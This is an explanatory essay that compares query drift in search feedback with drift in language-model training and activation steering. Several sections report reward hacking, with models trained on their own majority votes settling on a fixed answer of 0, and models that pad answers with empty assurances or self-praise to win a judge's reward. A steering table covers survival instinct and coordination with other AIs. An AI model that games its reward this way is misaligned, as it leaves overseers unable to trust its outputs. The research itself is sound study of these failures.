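*Improving Automatic Query Expansion* (Mitra, Singhal and Buckley, 1998) describes a query about recycling tyres for which only 4 of the top 20 documents were relevant. Feedback from those 20 moved the search towards plastic and glass. Across 199 queries, feedback raised the average score but made about a third of the searches worse. A searcher who sees only the final results can't easily tell whether feedback made their search worse.

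### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose the vocabulary is again tyre, recycling and plastic, and the query is (1, 1, 0). Suppose also that every relevant document is (1, 1, 0) and every other result is (0, 1, 1). The relevant documents score 2 and the others score 1, a lead of 1.

Let p be the share of the feedback set that is relevant. The mean of the set is (p, 1, 1 − p), so with α = 1 the new query is

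(1 + βp, 1 + β, β(1 − p))

A relevant document now scores 2 + β + βp and any other scores 1 + 2β − βp. The lead is the difference:

lead = 1 + β(2p − 1)

If 4 of the 20 documents are relevant, p is 0.2. If β = 1, the lead falls from 1 to 0.4. If β = 2, it falls to −0.2, and the articles about plastic come first.

In this example, feedback increases the lead when more than half of the feedback set is relevant and reduces it when less than half is. On average, 57% of the results in Albishre's top tens were relevant, so many individual queries could fall below half. That would produce the pattern Mitra and colleagues found, in which average performance improves while many searches get worse.

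Unsuitable documents do the most damage when they share a subject. The dividing line is at a half only because all the unsuitable documents are about plastic. If the other 16 documents were each about recycling a different material, and each material had its own position in the vector, the average weight of each material would be 0.8/16 = 0.05, compared with 0.2 for "tyre". The relevant documents would lead any one of the others by 1 + β(0.2 − 0.05), so feedback would help even though 80% of its examples were wrong.

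Repeating the process can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the collection has only four relevant documents and hundreds about plastic, and β is 0.5. The first round lowers the lead from 1 to 0.7. If the system starts each round from the previous round's query, the lead falls by another 0.3 each time and reaches −0.2 after the fourth round. Articles about plastic then fill the top 20, so the next feedback set contains nothing relevant and the lead drops to −0.7. If the system instead returns to the original query each time and adds only the latest feedback, the lead stays at 0.7 in every round.

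### Ways to prevent drift

The last calculation suggests the most common remedy, which is to keep some weight on the original query in every round. A widely used feedback method called RM3 does this with the formula

new query = λ × original query + (1 − λ) × words from the feedback documents

In the tyre example, any λ above 0.5 keeps the relevant documents ahead, even if the feedback set contains none of them. But a high λ also limits how much good feedback can add.

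A system can also let the query change freely and combine the old and new rankings at the end. Kurland, Lee and Domshlak (2006), in *Better than the Real Thing?*, tested this with a method that uses the documents from one round as the queries for the next. Each document's final score was a weighted average of its scores in the last round and on the original query. The table shows average precision (%) on three collections.

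| Method | AP89 | AP88+89 | LA+FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 20.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| Feedback with no protection against drift | 22.8 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| Only the top results go forward to the next round | 19.7 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| Original query re-sorts the final results | 22.8 | 28.3 | 22.5 |
| Final score combines the last round and the original query | 24.5 | 30.3 | 23.0 |

Passing on only the top results did worse than no protection at all. This method uses the current ranking to decide which documents are safe, and that ranking may already have drifted. Combining the scores did best on all three collections. The best results without protection came from a small number of rounds, while the protected versions did best with more. Kurland and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best scores on these same queries, so the gains on new queries would probably be smaller.

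Another remedy is to count a document as an example only if it covers every aspect of the request. A document would have to mention both tyres and recycling, which would exclude all the articles about plastic. Mitra and colleagues used Boolean filters of this kind. They also developed an automatic version that gives less credit for a query word that usually occurs alongside another query word, because the two may cover the same aspect.

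Such a filter will reject some relevant documents. Albishre found that relevant documents in the top ten contained an average of 76% of the query's main words, compared with 60% for those ranked from 51 to 100. Losing some relevant documents matters less here than in the final results, because a system needs only a few good examples. But the ones that remain will use much the same words as the searcher, so they will add fewer new words.

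A system can also skip feedback when the first results look poor. Albishre describes a 2024 method by Datta and colleagues that does this. Skipping feedback can avoid some losses, but it doesn't improve a poor search. The system also has to recognise poor results without knowing which documents are relevant. BM25's scores are a weak guide, since their correlation with people's relevance judgments was only 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

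### Letting a language model check the examples

A language model can also filter the feedback documents, as in Jedidi and Lin's experiments. In *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Otero and Parapar (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether each top result was relevant, then ran RM3 on the ones it accepted. All the words RM3 added to the query came from documents in the collection, so the model couldn't add invented ones.

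In the first version, the model saw only a short query. In the second, it also saw the written description that TREC gives its human judges, which explains what counts as relevant. These are the average precision scores:

| Source of the examples | AP88–89 | ROBUST04 | WT10G |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.221 | 0.183 | 0.152 |
| Top results, unchecked | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.159 |
| Results accepted using the query | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.172 |
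| Results accepted using the query and description | 0.334 | 0.239 | 0.212 |
| Only results that human judges marked relevant | 0.385 | 0.275 | 0.283 |

The model closed 9% to 18% of the gap between unchecked results and human judgments with the query alone, and 42% to 52% with the description. The real gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the last row uses the same human judgments to choose the examples and to score the search.

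The description also sharply reduced the number of queries that feedback made worse, although Otero and Parapar don't give the figures. A few sentences about the goal therefore improved the filter more than the model's general ability to judge relevance did, but somebody has to write them. The shop could write a description for its own system that specifies, for instance, whether a reply counts as good if it solves the problem but ignores the customer's complaint.

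A smaller model trained specifically to judge relevance filtered better than Llama on three of four collections when both were given only the query.

### When the person changes their mind

All these remedies assume that the original query still expresses what the person wants. Marcia Bates disputed this in *The Design of Browsing and Berrypicking Techniques for the Online Search Interface* (1989). She compared searching to picking berries because people gather useful information a little at a time. She argued that what they find can change both their query and their goal.

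The goal is most likely to change in searches that run for a long time. In *Incremental Relevance Feedback for Information Filtering*, Allan (1996) studied systems that monitor a stream of new documents for months or years and learn from a few judgments at a time. He first tested searches in which the goal stayed the same. Feedback in small batches worked about as well as one large batch, as long as the system kept some information from earlier rounds. When it kept nothing and used only the latest sixteenth of the judgments, average precision fell by about 15%.

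He then simulated a change of interest by joining pairs of related queries. In one pair, the searcher began with uses of fibre optics and moved on to the companies that make the equipment. The system received judgments for the old topic first, then for documents relevant to both, then for the new topic. It added the original query back in every round, as many protections against drift do. In the end, it scored about a quarter lower than a system given only the new query and its judgments.

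The system did better when it reduced the weight of everything it had stored, by 10% or 50%, before adding each round's new judgments. After four rounds, a judgment keeps 66% of its weight at the 10% rate and 6% at the 50% rate. The 50% rate suited these searches, but it would discard useful evidence if the goal hadn't changed. Original queries did even more harm when the new topic was almost unrelated, as when a search about Greenpeace turned into one about corrupt officials.

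Allan uses "query drift" to mean a change in a person's interest, whereas later researchers usually use it to mean the system's error. The two need opposite treatment, because keeping the original query corrects the system's error but makes it harder to follow the person's changing interest.

The same thing happens when people judge AI systems. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed nine practitioners grading language model outputs. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading led them to add new criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of failure, and to reinterpret some of the old ones.

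The shop can tell these changes apart by asking staff to relabel some old replies without seeing the first labels. If the labels are the same but the system now handles those messages differently, the system has probably drifted. If staff now agree in rejecting replies they used to accept, their goal has probably changed. The shop should then correct or drop the old labels, because they no longer describe what it wants.

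### Models that learn from their own votes

Developers of language models also want to use fewer labels. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One way to score answers without knowing the right one is to count the model's most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a version that repeats this majority vote as training changes the model. The method resembles pseudo-relevance feedback, with the majority answer in place of the top results.

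He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to a single problem. Let m be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. If each round of training went as far as its formula allows, the new probability would be

m′ = fm / (fm + 1 − m)

where f is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly training penalises changes to the model. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by f, and nothing in the formula depends on whether that answer is right.

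Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right one 30% of the time, and other answers 20% of the time. With f = 2, the share of the wrong answer rises to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% over four rounds, while the share of the right answer falls to under 4%. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction.

He and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers kept getting more consistent with each other but became less accurate. The most stable settings they found only delayed this collapse, to about 1,000 training steps.

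*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, a model answered 0 to a question about the amount of sugar in a solution and to another about the speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning contained the correct answer each time. It still received full reward, because all its attempts gave 0 as the answer.

### Why a penalty isn't an original query

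Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which seems equivalent to keeping weight on the original query. When He and colleagues added one, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less stable.

One reason for the collapse may be that the penalty was weak. If b is the penalty's strength and training always measures the distance from the same starting model, their formula allows the odds of the majority answer to grow by a total factor of e^(1/b). They used b = 0.005, which gives e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. With b = 1, the factor would be only 2.7, so an answer that started at 50% would stop at 73%. Actual training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but their experiment doesn't rule out that a much stronger penalty would prevent collapse, although such a penalty would also hold back improvement.

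A stronger penalty still couldn't do everything that an original query does. The query is evidence from the person about what they want. The starting model contains useful knowledge, but if its majority answer to a problem is wrong, staying close to the model preserves the mistake.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, found a similar limit for methods that reward variety. They proved that, when training on a single problem, a method that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order of probability. Such a method can stop the right answer from disappearing, but can't move it ahead of a more common wrong one. In their test on maths problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was right. But a single attempt was less likely to be right than with ordinary majority-vote training.

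Variety is also easier to preserve early. In one version of the model with ten possible answers, the pull towards variety has to be nearly three times as strong once one answer has half the probability as when all ten are equally likely.

### Errors that cancel out

So far, training on votes looks worse than pseudo-relevance feedback, but training a language model on one problem can improve its answers to others. This is because the model uses the same internal numbers for every problem, whereas a search system builds a separate query for each search.

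He and colleagues trained their model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, yet its accuracy rose on two separate sets of competition problems. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that with a small set the model learns those particular problems without changing much elsewhere.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a related result. After majority-vote training, wrong majority answers on held-out problems became correct about three times as often as they would have if the model had answered again without the training. The proposed explanation is that the errors in the votes are partly independent, so their effects on the model tend to cancel out across many problems. Similarly, the unsuitable documents in the tyre search with 16 different materials did little harm because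 they had so little in common. Training on true answers still produced a more accurate model in the end.

Errors stop cancelling out when the model finds one response, such as answering 0, that earns reward on every problem. A search system can't produce such a response because it doesn't write the documents it ranks.

### Judges that the model learns to persuade

A model can also judge answers directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a model solve school maths problems, then asked it whether each answer was correct. The more probability the model gave to "Yes", the higher the reward. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching that of a model trained on the true answers.

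With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that the answer must be correct. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the same tricks worked on most of them.

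A small amount of outside information worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 10% of the judging prompts, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar remedy for a model that learned to earn reward by praising its own output. Part of the reward came from a program that checked the output against fixed rules, so praise couldn't affect that part. These checks are closer to an original query than a penalty is, because they contain information about the goal that doesn't depend on the model.

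The shop could do the same by having staff label a small random share of replies in every round, even if a model grades the rest. The 1% figure comes from maths problems with one correct answer, and judging warmth or tact would probably require labelling a larger share.

### Starting again with fresh judgments

Returning to the starting point helps when new judgments arrive in each round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small models on preference data for four rounds. In each round, a much larger model stood in for people and compared pairs of the current model's answers. The researchers used its choices to train a new reward model, which guided the next round of training.

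Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable approach. When each round continued from the latest model instead, the model learned to exploit errors in the reward model in the early rounds and didn't recover, even with new comparisons. With comparisons selected the same way, the version that restarted improved in every round. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest model brought steady improvement but didn't catch up with the version that restarted.

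The best version restarted but still trained the new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds. The judge's standards never changed in this experiment, so the old comparisons were as valid as the new ones. If the judges were people who revised their criteria as they went, as Shankar and colleagues' participants did, keeping every old comparison could train the model toward a goal they had abandoned.

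## Steering a model with a vector made from examples

Training changes a model's weights, so mistakes can be hard to undo. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations without changing its weights, and the effect ends as soon as the program stops adding the vector. The usual way to compute this vector from examples closely resembles Rocchio's formula.

### The procedure

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, described a method that many later studies use. For a trait such as honesty, it has four steps:

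1. Collect pairs of texts in which one text shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. They ended one copy of each question with the letter of the answer that showed the trait, and the other copy with the letter of the other answer.
2. Run all the texts through the model and record the activation at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
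3. Subtract the mean activation of the negative texts from the mean activation of the positive texts. The difference is the steering vector.
4. While the model writes, multiply the vector by a chosen strength, s, and add it to the activation at that layer for each new piece of text.

In a single formula, this is

new activation = old activation + s × (mean of positive activations − mean of negative activations)

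A negative strength pushes the model away from the trait. The choice of layer matters, so researchers usually test all of them. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect.

### How it compares with Rocchio's formula

The steering formula is Rocchio's with α = 1 and β = γ = s, except that the old activation takes the place of the original query. A searcher's query states the goal, but the activation reflects whatever message the model is answering. A customer's question about a parcel, for example, contains nothing about the developer's wish for honesty. Only the examples express that wish, so if they are misleading, the sum contains no original request to limit the damage.

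Steering also differs from search in that the model writes new text instead of ranking existing documents. Doubling every number in a search query leaves the ranking unchanged, but doubling the steering strength can turn a slight change of tone into nonsense. A searcher can also see from the results that a search about tyres has drifted towards plastic, while someone using a steered model normally sees one answer and has no near misses to compare it with.

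Salton and Buckley got their best results from Rocchio's formula when β was three times γ, but steering needs equal weights because the activations for different texts have so much in common. Suppose the first number in an activation represents honesty and the second represents something all the texts share, such as being in English. If the positive mean is (1, 10) and the negative mean is (0, 10), equal weights give (1, 0). Reducing γ to a third of β gives (1, 6.67), which mostly represents English. Word-count vectors have less of this problem because most of their entries are zero.

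### Features that accompany the trait

Subtraction removes only what the two sets share equally. Suppose the two features are now honesty and length, and the honest texts happen to be longer. The positive texts average (1, 0.6) and the negative texts average (0, 0.2), so the vector is

(1, 0.6) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.4)

A strength of 3 adds 3 units of honesty and 1.2 units of length. Someone who checked only for honesty would think the vector worked, and raising the strength to get more honesty would make the answers even longer.

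Balanced pairs remove this confound. If each honest text has a dishonest partner of the same length, both sets have the same average length, say 0.4. The vector is then (1, 0.4) − (0, 0.4) = (1, 0), and adding it at any strength leaves length unchanged. The pairing itself doesn't affect the calculation, since the average of the paired differences always equals the difference between the two means, but it makes the two sets easier to match.

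The same thing happens with real models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age vector for an image generator, computed from descriptions in which the old people were mostly men. The vector changed people's gender along with their age. The proposed remedy is to balance the pairs and use only the words that relate to the intended concept.

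Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a confound in the answers Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave to short logic problems. Its answer was always that the conclusion followed from the premise. This was right for inferring "Bob is a friend of Alice" from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but wrong for inferring "Alice is married to herself" from "Alice is married to Bob".

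A vector computed from the model's successes and failures appeared to fix the fault completely when the researchers applied it only to the kinds of problem the model had been getting wrong. But the vector mainly represented the answer "contradiction" rather than better logic. When they applied it to kinds of problem the model had already mastered, the model called valid conclusions contradictions, and its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%.

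Balancing works only for features that somebody has thought of. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) looked for overlooked features by training a sparse autoencoder on the differences between positive and negative activations. This kind of network breaks vectors down into a small number of parts. A vector computed from unsafe and safe answers contained parts related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Somebody still has to decide which parts belong to the goal.

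### Inputs that move the wrong way

Pseudo-relevance feedback often improves average search performance but makes many individual searches worse. Several groups have tested for the same pattern in steering and found it.

In an early test, Panickssery and colleagues tried steering seven behaviours, using 50 held-out questions for each. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, steering at a strength of 1 increased the average probability of the answer showing the behaviour for six of the seven behaviours. The exception was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

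Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at how steering affected individual inputs in 40 datasets, using two models. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had balanced the data so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B, which should have kept the letter from influencing the vector. Even so, some vectors worked better when that answer was A, and others when it was B.

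Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar variation in 36 datasets. They computed each vector from 250 pairs, tested it on 500 questions, and measured the change in the model's relative preference for one answer over the other. Overall, this preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the test inputs, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. The preference could move the wrong way even if the model's final answer stayed the same. The average can still rise when many inputs get worse. For example, if two-thirds of the inputs improve by 3 points and the rest get worse by 1.5, the average rises by 1.5.

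In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 320 random vectors. They adjusted the strengths so that every vector disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. The real vector had a larger average effect on 128 test inputs than any random one. But it made the result worse by 1.5 points or more on at least seven inputs, compared with an average improvement of 4.2, and the researchers could not show that it did better than random vectors on these worst cases. By contrast, a vector that made models continue English text in French passed both the average and worst-case tests in two models.

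Vectors can also become less reliable when the instructions around a question change. Tan and colleagues computed vectors with one set of instructions and used them with others. The vectors that worked well with the original instructions usually still worked with the new ones, but on average they had less effect.

### When the examples point in different directions

Rocchio's formula fails when the relevant documents form separate clusters, because their mean falls between them. In steering, clusters of positive texts are not a problem if every pair differs in the same way. Suppose the two features are topic and honesty. The positive texts are (5, 1) for medicine and (0, 1) for sport, and the negative texts paired with them are (5, 0) and (0, 0). The positive texts are far apart, but both differences are (0, 1). *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that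 the mean difference is exactly the right vector in this case. When the differences vary, adding their mean only moves the average of the negative texts to the average of the positive texts.

Braun and colleagues measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. If two pairs have the differences (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the vector is their average, (1, 0), and the agreement is 0.89. If the differences are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the vector is (0.2, 0) and the agreement is only 0.20, because the second components, which make up most of each difference, cancel out. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

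A second useful sign was how clearly the positive and negative activations separated along the vector, calculated as

d′ = distance between the two means / typical spread within each set

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. However, they measured separation by the difference between the two averages, without dividing it by the spread of the individual texts. A large difference doesn't mean the two groups are well separated if the texts within them vary even more, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about d′.

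Better wording of the examples may not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing them, with or without instructions and demonstrations. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The model may therefore have no single direction for some behaviours. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports direct evidence of this for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Individual activations needed to move in directions that formed distinct clusters, so a single vector was a compromise between them.

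Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, tested whether using several directions works better. Their models answered questions about images that involved spatial relations, counting, distance or depth. For each of these four tasks, the researchers sorted the examples into five clusters. When a new question arrived, the system found the three most similar clusters and added a weighted combination of their directions. Average accuracy (%) on the four tasks was:

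| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.94 | 77.40 |
| Random vector | 52.34 | 77.05 |
| One mean vector for all examples | 49.72 | 77.39 |
| Directions from the three nearest clusters | 68.00 | 80.84 |

This was an unusually hard test for a single vector, because the same vector had to work for four tasks at once. But the clusters' directions also differed within each task. For questions about distance, the five directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, so they were nearly at right angles. The mean of five equally long directions at right angles has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to each of them. An earlier method that also used clusters scored only 51.05 on LLaVA, so the gain depends on more than dividing up the examples.

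The evidence therefore supports applying this lesson from search to steering, except that steering depends on whether the pairs are consistent with each other rather than on whether the positive texts are similar.

### Several kinds of counterexample

Search systems do better in some settings when they compare each document with the closest counterexample instead of the average of all counterexamples. Applying this to steering is still mainly an analogy. Dishonest texts could include lies, misleading omissions and flattery, and an ordinary steering vector averages them all.

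The most similar work was done for other purposes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) contrasts a target concept with several others and keeps the part of the target's direction that helps distinguish it from them, but the result is still one vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues subtract the most similar negative activation from each positive one. This is closer to the remedy used in search, but they did it to break vectors into parts.

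Well-matched pairs may make separate negative vectors unnecessary. If a lie about medicine is paired with an honest text about medicine, subtracting one from the other removes the topic, however varied the other negative texts are. Separate vectors would be more useful if lies and omissions differ from honesty in different ways. In that case, agreement between the pairs should be low, so a developer could check for this before making separate vectors.

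### How many pairs

Adding examples eventually stops changing a steering vector much, but this takes far more examples than the six or so relevant documents in the search experiments. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared vectors computed from smaller sets of pairs with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs for each dataset. Vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity to the reference above 0.9 on most datasets, and vectors from 150 pairs had one above 0.95. The smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs, so the match is somewhat closer than it would be with new pairs.

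A simple calculation shows why so many pairs are necessary. Suppose each pair's difference contains the same signal plus random variation that is r times as long, spread over thousands of positions. Averaging n pairs shrinks the variation by a factor of √n, so the similarity between the vector and the true signal is about

1 / √(1 + r²/n)

If r is 4, this gives 0.62 for 10 pairs, 0.93 for 100 and 0.95 for 150. If r is 1, 10 pairs are enough to reach 0.95. Braun's results fit this pattern, since vectors settled faster for the behaviours that were easier to steer.

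Vectors made from more pairs of examples can also work at higher strengths. Bas and Novak found this with vectors for a vegan persona, which worked best at low strengths when they were made from few examples.

A stable vector can still be the wrong one, because adding pairs with the same confound only makes the estimate of that wrong vector more precise. These experiments also don't show whether a very large set of pairs eventually makes steering worse, as a very large set often did in search.

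### Examples that do harm

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this lesson in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* by corrupting some of the 800 pairs used to make each vector, across three models and six behaviours. The type of error mattered as much as the number of bad pairs. Steering was mostly unaffected when 10% to 20% of the pairs were bad, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

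Swapping the labels of some pairs mainly makes the vector shorter. If v is the correct vector and a share p of typical pairs have their labels the wrong way round, the result is

(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v

Swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector to 60% of its proper length, which a higher steering strength can make up for. Replacing some examples with random text also shortened the vector but barely changed its direction.

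Pairs that show a different behaviour do more damage because they change the vector's direction. If the intended behaviour has vector v and 30% of the pairs show another behaviour with vector w, the result is 0.7v + 0.3w, and increasing the steering strength increases both parts. In the experiments, such pairs weakened the intended behaviour in some cases and introduced the other one. Similarly, in a search for Nobel prize winners, a relevant document about Yasser Arafat pulls the search towards the Middle East.

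Replacing the ordinary mean with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre often prevented most of the damage. This worked less reliably when the intended and unwanted behaviours were similar. Most other methods for calculating a mean from unreliable data didn't help. Giving less weight to distant examples could also reduce the influence of a rare but legitimate one.

Correct examples also differ in how useful they are. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vector meant to improve a model's reasoning on maths problems. Keeping only the examples that passed a stability test raised accuracy from 42.6% to 49.6%. Random selections of the same size averaged 42.5%, so the gain came from the choice of examples rather than their reduced number. A stricter test left too few examples, and accuracy fell again.

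The choice of questions also affects the vector's direction. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) took two sets of 80 question pairs and subtracted wrong answers from correct ones in each. The two vectors pointed in different directions, although the labels meant the same thing in both sets.

### Steering or prompting?

A written instruction is the obvious alternative to a steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried both on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The table gives the average probability of the answer that showed each behaviour.

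| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

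The vector beat the instruction on four behaviours, and combining the two worked best on five. But choosing between two answers is much easier than writing a good one, because the model can't go off topic.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting two Gemma models to include a given concept in their written answers, using 500 concepts. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting scored 0.894 on average, three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and difference-in-means vectors scored 0.239. Prompting scored 0.71 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while the vectors scored 0.24 on both.

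The same vectors were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A vector can therefore work well for detecting a concept without working well for steering a model to produce it.

The examples in this test may have put the vectors at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma models wrote the negative ones, so the vectors could include differences in style between the models. Other ways of finding vectors may work better. Wu and colleagues' trained method scored 0.543, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders, which scored only 0.165 in the original test, can outperform simple baselines.

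Bas and Novak's experiments suggest that the kind of goal matters. They followed the recipe from Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Five instructions that encouraged a trait and five that discouraged it, each combined with 20 questions, supplied 200 examples per behaviour. Another language model scored how strongly Llama 3.1 8B showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100:

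| Kind of behaviour | Vector | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Vectors did about as well as instructions on general tendencies and much worse on roles that require specific knowledge. Steered answers were also much less relevant to the question, with an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that received instructions. Those averages cover all the trials, which may include some where the steering was too strong. As steering strength increased, the trait grew stronger at first and then weaker, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

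In this method, written instructions produce the examples, so somebody must already be able to describe the trait. The vector's main advantage is then that you can adjust its strength. If an instruction to "be warm" makes replies gushing, the shop might use a vector to make them slightly warmer instead. The shop should keep its refund policy in writing, because a vector for a general tendency conveys deadlines and exceptions poorly.

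### Checks before relying on a vector

A developer can use the following checks, which start with the cheapest:

1. Try a written instruction on the same inputs. Use a vector only if it does better, or if it adds something useful to the instruction.
2. Compare the positive and negative texts for length, topic, author and answer format. Balance any feature that differs, then compute the vector again.
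3. Measure how well the pairs agree. If agreement is low, look for mislabelled pairs and separate clusters before adding more examples.
4. Compute the vector from two separate halves of the examples. If the two versions point in clearly different directions, the set is too small or too mixed.
5. Choose the layer and strength on one set of inputs and test them on another. Score relevance and fluency as well as the trait, and write the test prompts the way real users would.
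6. Count the inputs that move the wrong way and read the worst answers. The developer should decide in advance how many failures are acceptable, since a few rude replies may matter less than a few dangerous ones.
7. Compare the vector with random ones at strengths that disturb neutral text equally. A harder test is to swap the positive and negative labels in randomly chosen pairs and recompute the vector. Luo and colleagues found that about a quarter of the vectors made this way still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the real one, so this comparison needs to include how similar the vectors are.
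8. Apply the vector to tasks that the model already does well and that use the same possible answers. Yuan and Vlachos suggest tasks with at least 95% accuracy. If the model starts giving the target answer where it is wrong, the vector is probably pushing it towards that answer regardless of the question.

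## Learning a goal from pairwise preferences

To compute a steering vector, someone has to sort texts by whether they show a trait. Someone who can't do this for a quality such as tact may still be able to say which of two replies is better. Developers of language models collect such choices as preference data. Search researchers were already learning from similar choices around 2001, using the links people clicked.

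### Clicks as comparisons

Whether someone clicks a search result depends on what else is on the page, so a click is not a reliable positive example. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) discusses a search engine that ran three ranking methods of clearly different quality. People clicked at almost the same average position, about sixth, with all three. They chose the most promising links they could see, however good or bad those were.

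Joachims therefore treated a click as a comparison. Suppose someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If they read down the list, they saw result 2 and passed over it before choosing result 3. Their clicks then imply that result 3 is better than result 2, and that result 7 is better than results 2, 4, 5 and 6. Result 1 appears in none of these comparisons because there was nothing above it.

All five comparisons favour a lower result over a higher one, so a system trained on them alone would learn only reasons to change its current ranking. To keep the new ranking fairly close to the old one, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons for each clicked result, each favouring the clicked result over another picked at random.

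About 20 people in an AI research group used his search engine for three weeks, and it learned from 260 of their queries. He then merged its ranking with Google's into one list that gave both equal prominence. On 29 of 88 queries, people clicked more links from the learned ranking, and on 13 they clicked more of Google's. On the other 46, they clicked equally on both or on neither. These users had similar interests, which made the task easier than ranking results for everyone.

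In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eye movements to check whether clicking on one search result means preferring it to another. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". The full results are in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more.

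For some students, the researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results. When the first result shown had the more relevant summary, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When the second was more relevant, they clicked on it alone 7 times, but still clicked on the first alone 10 times.

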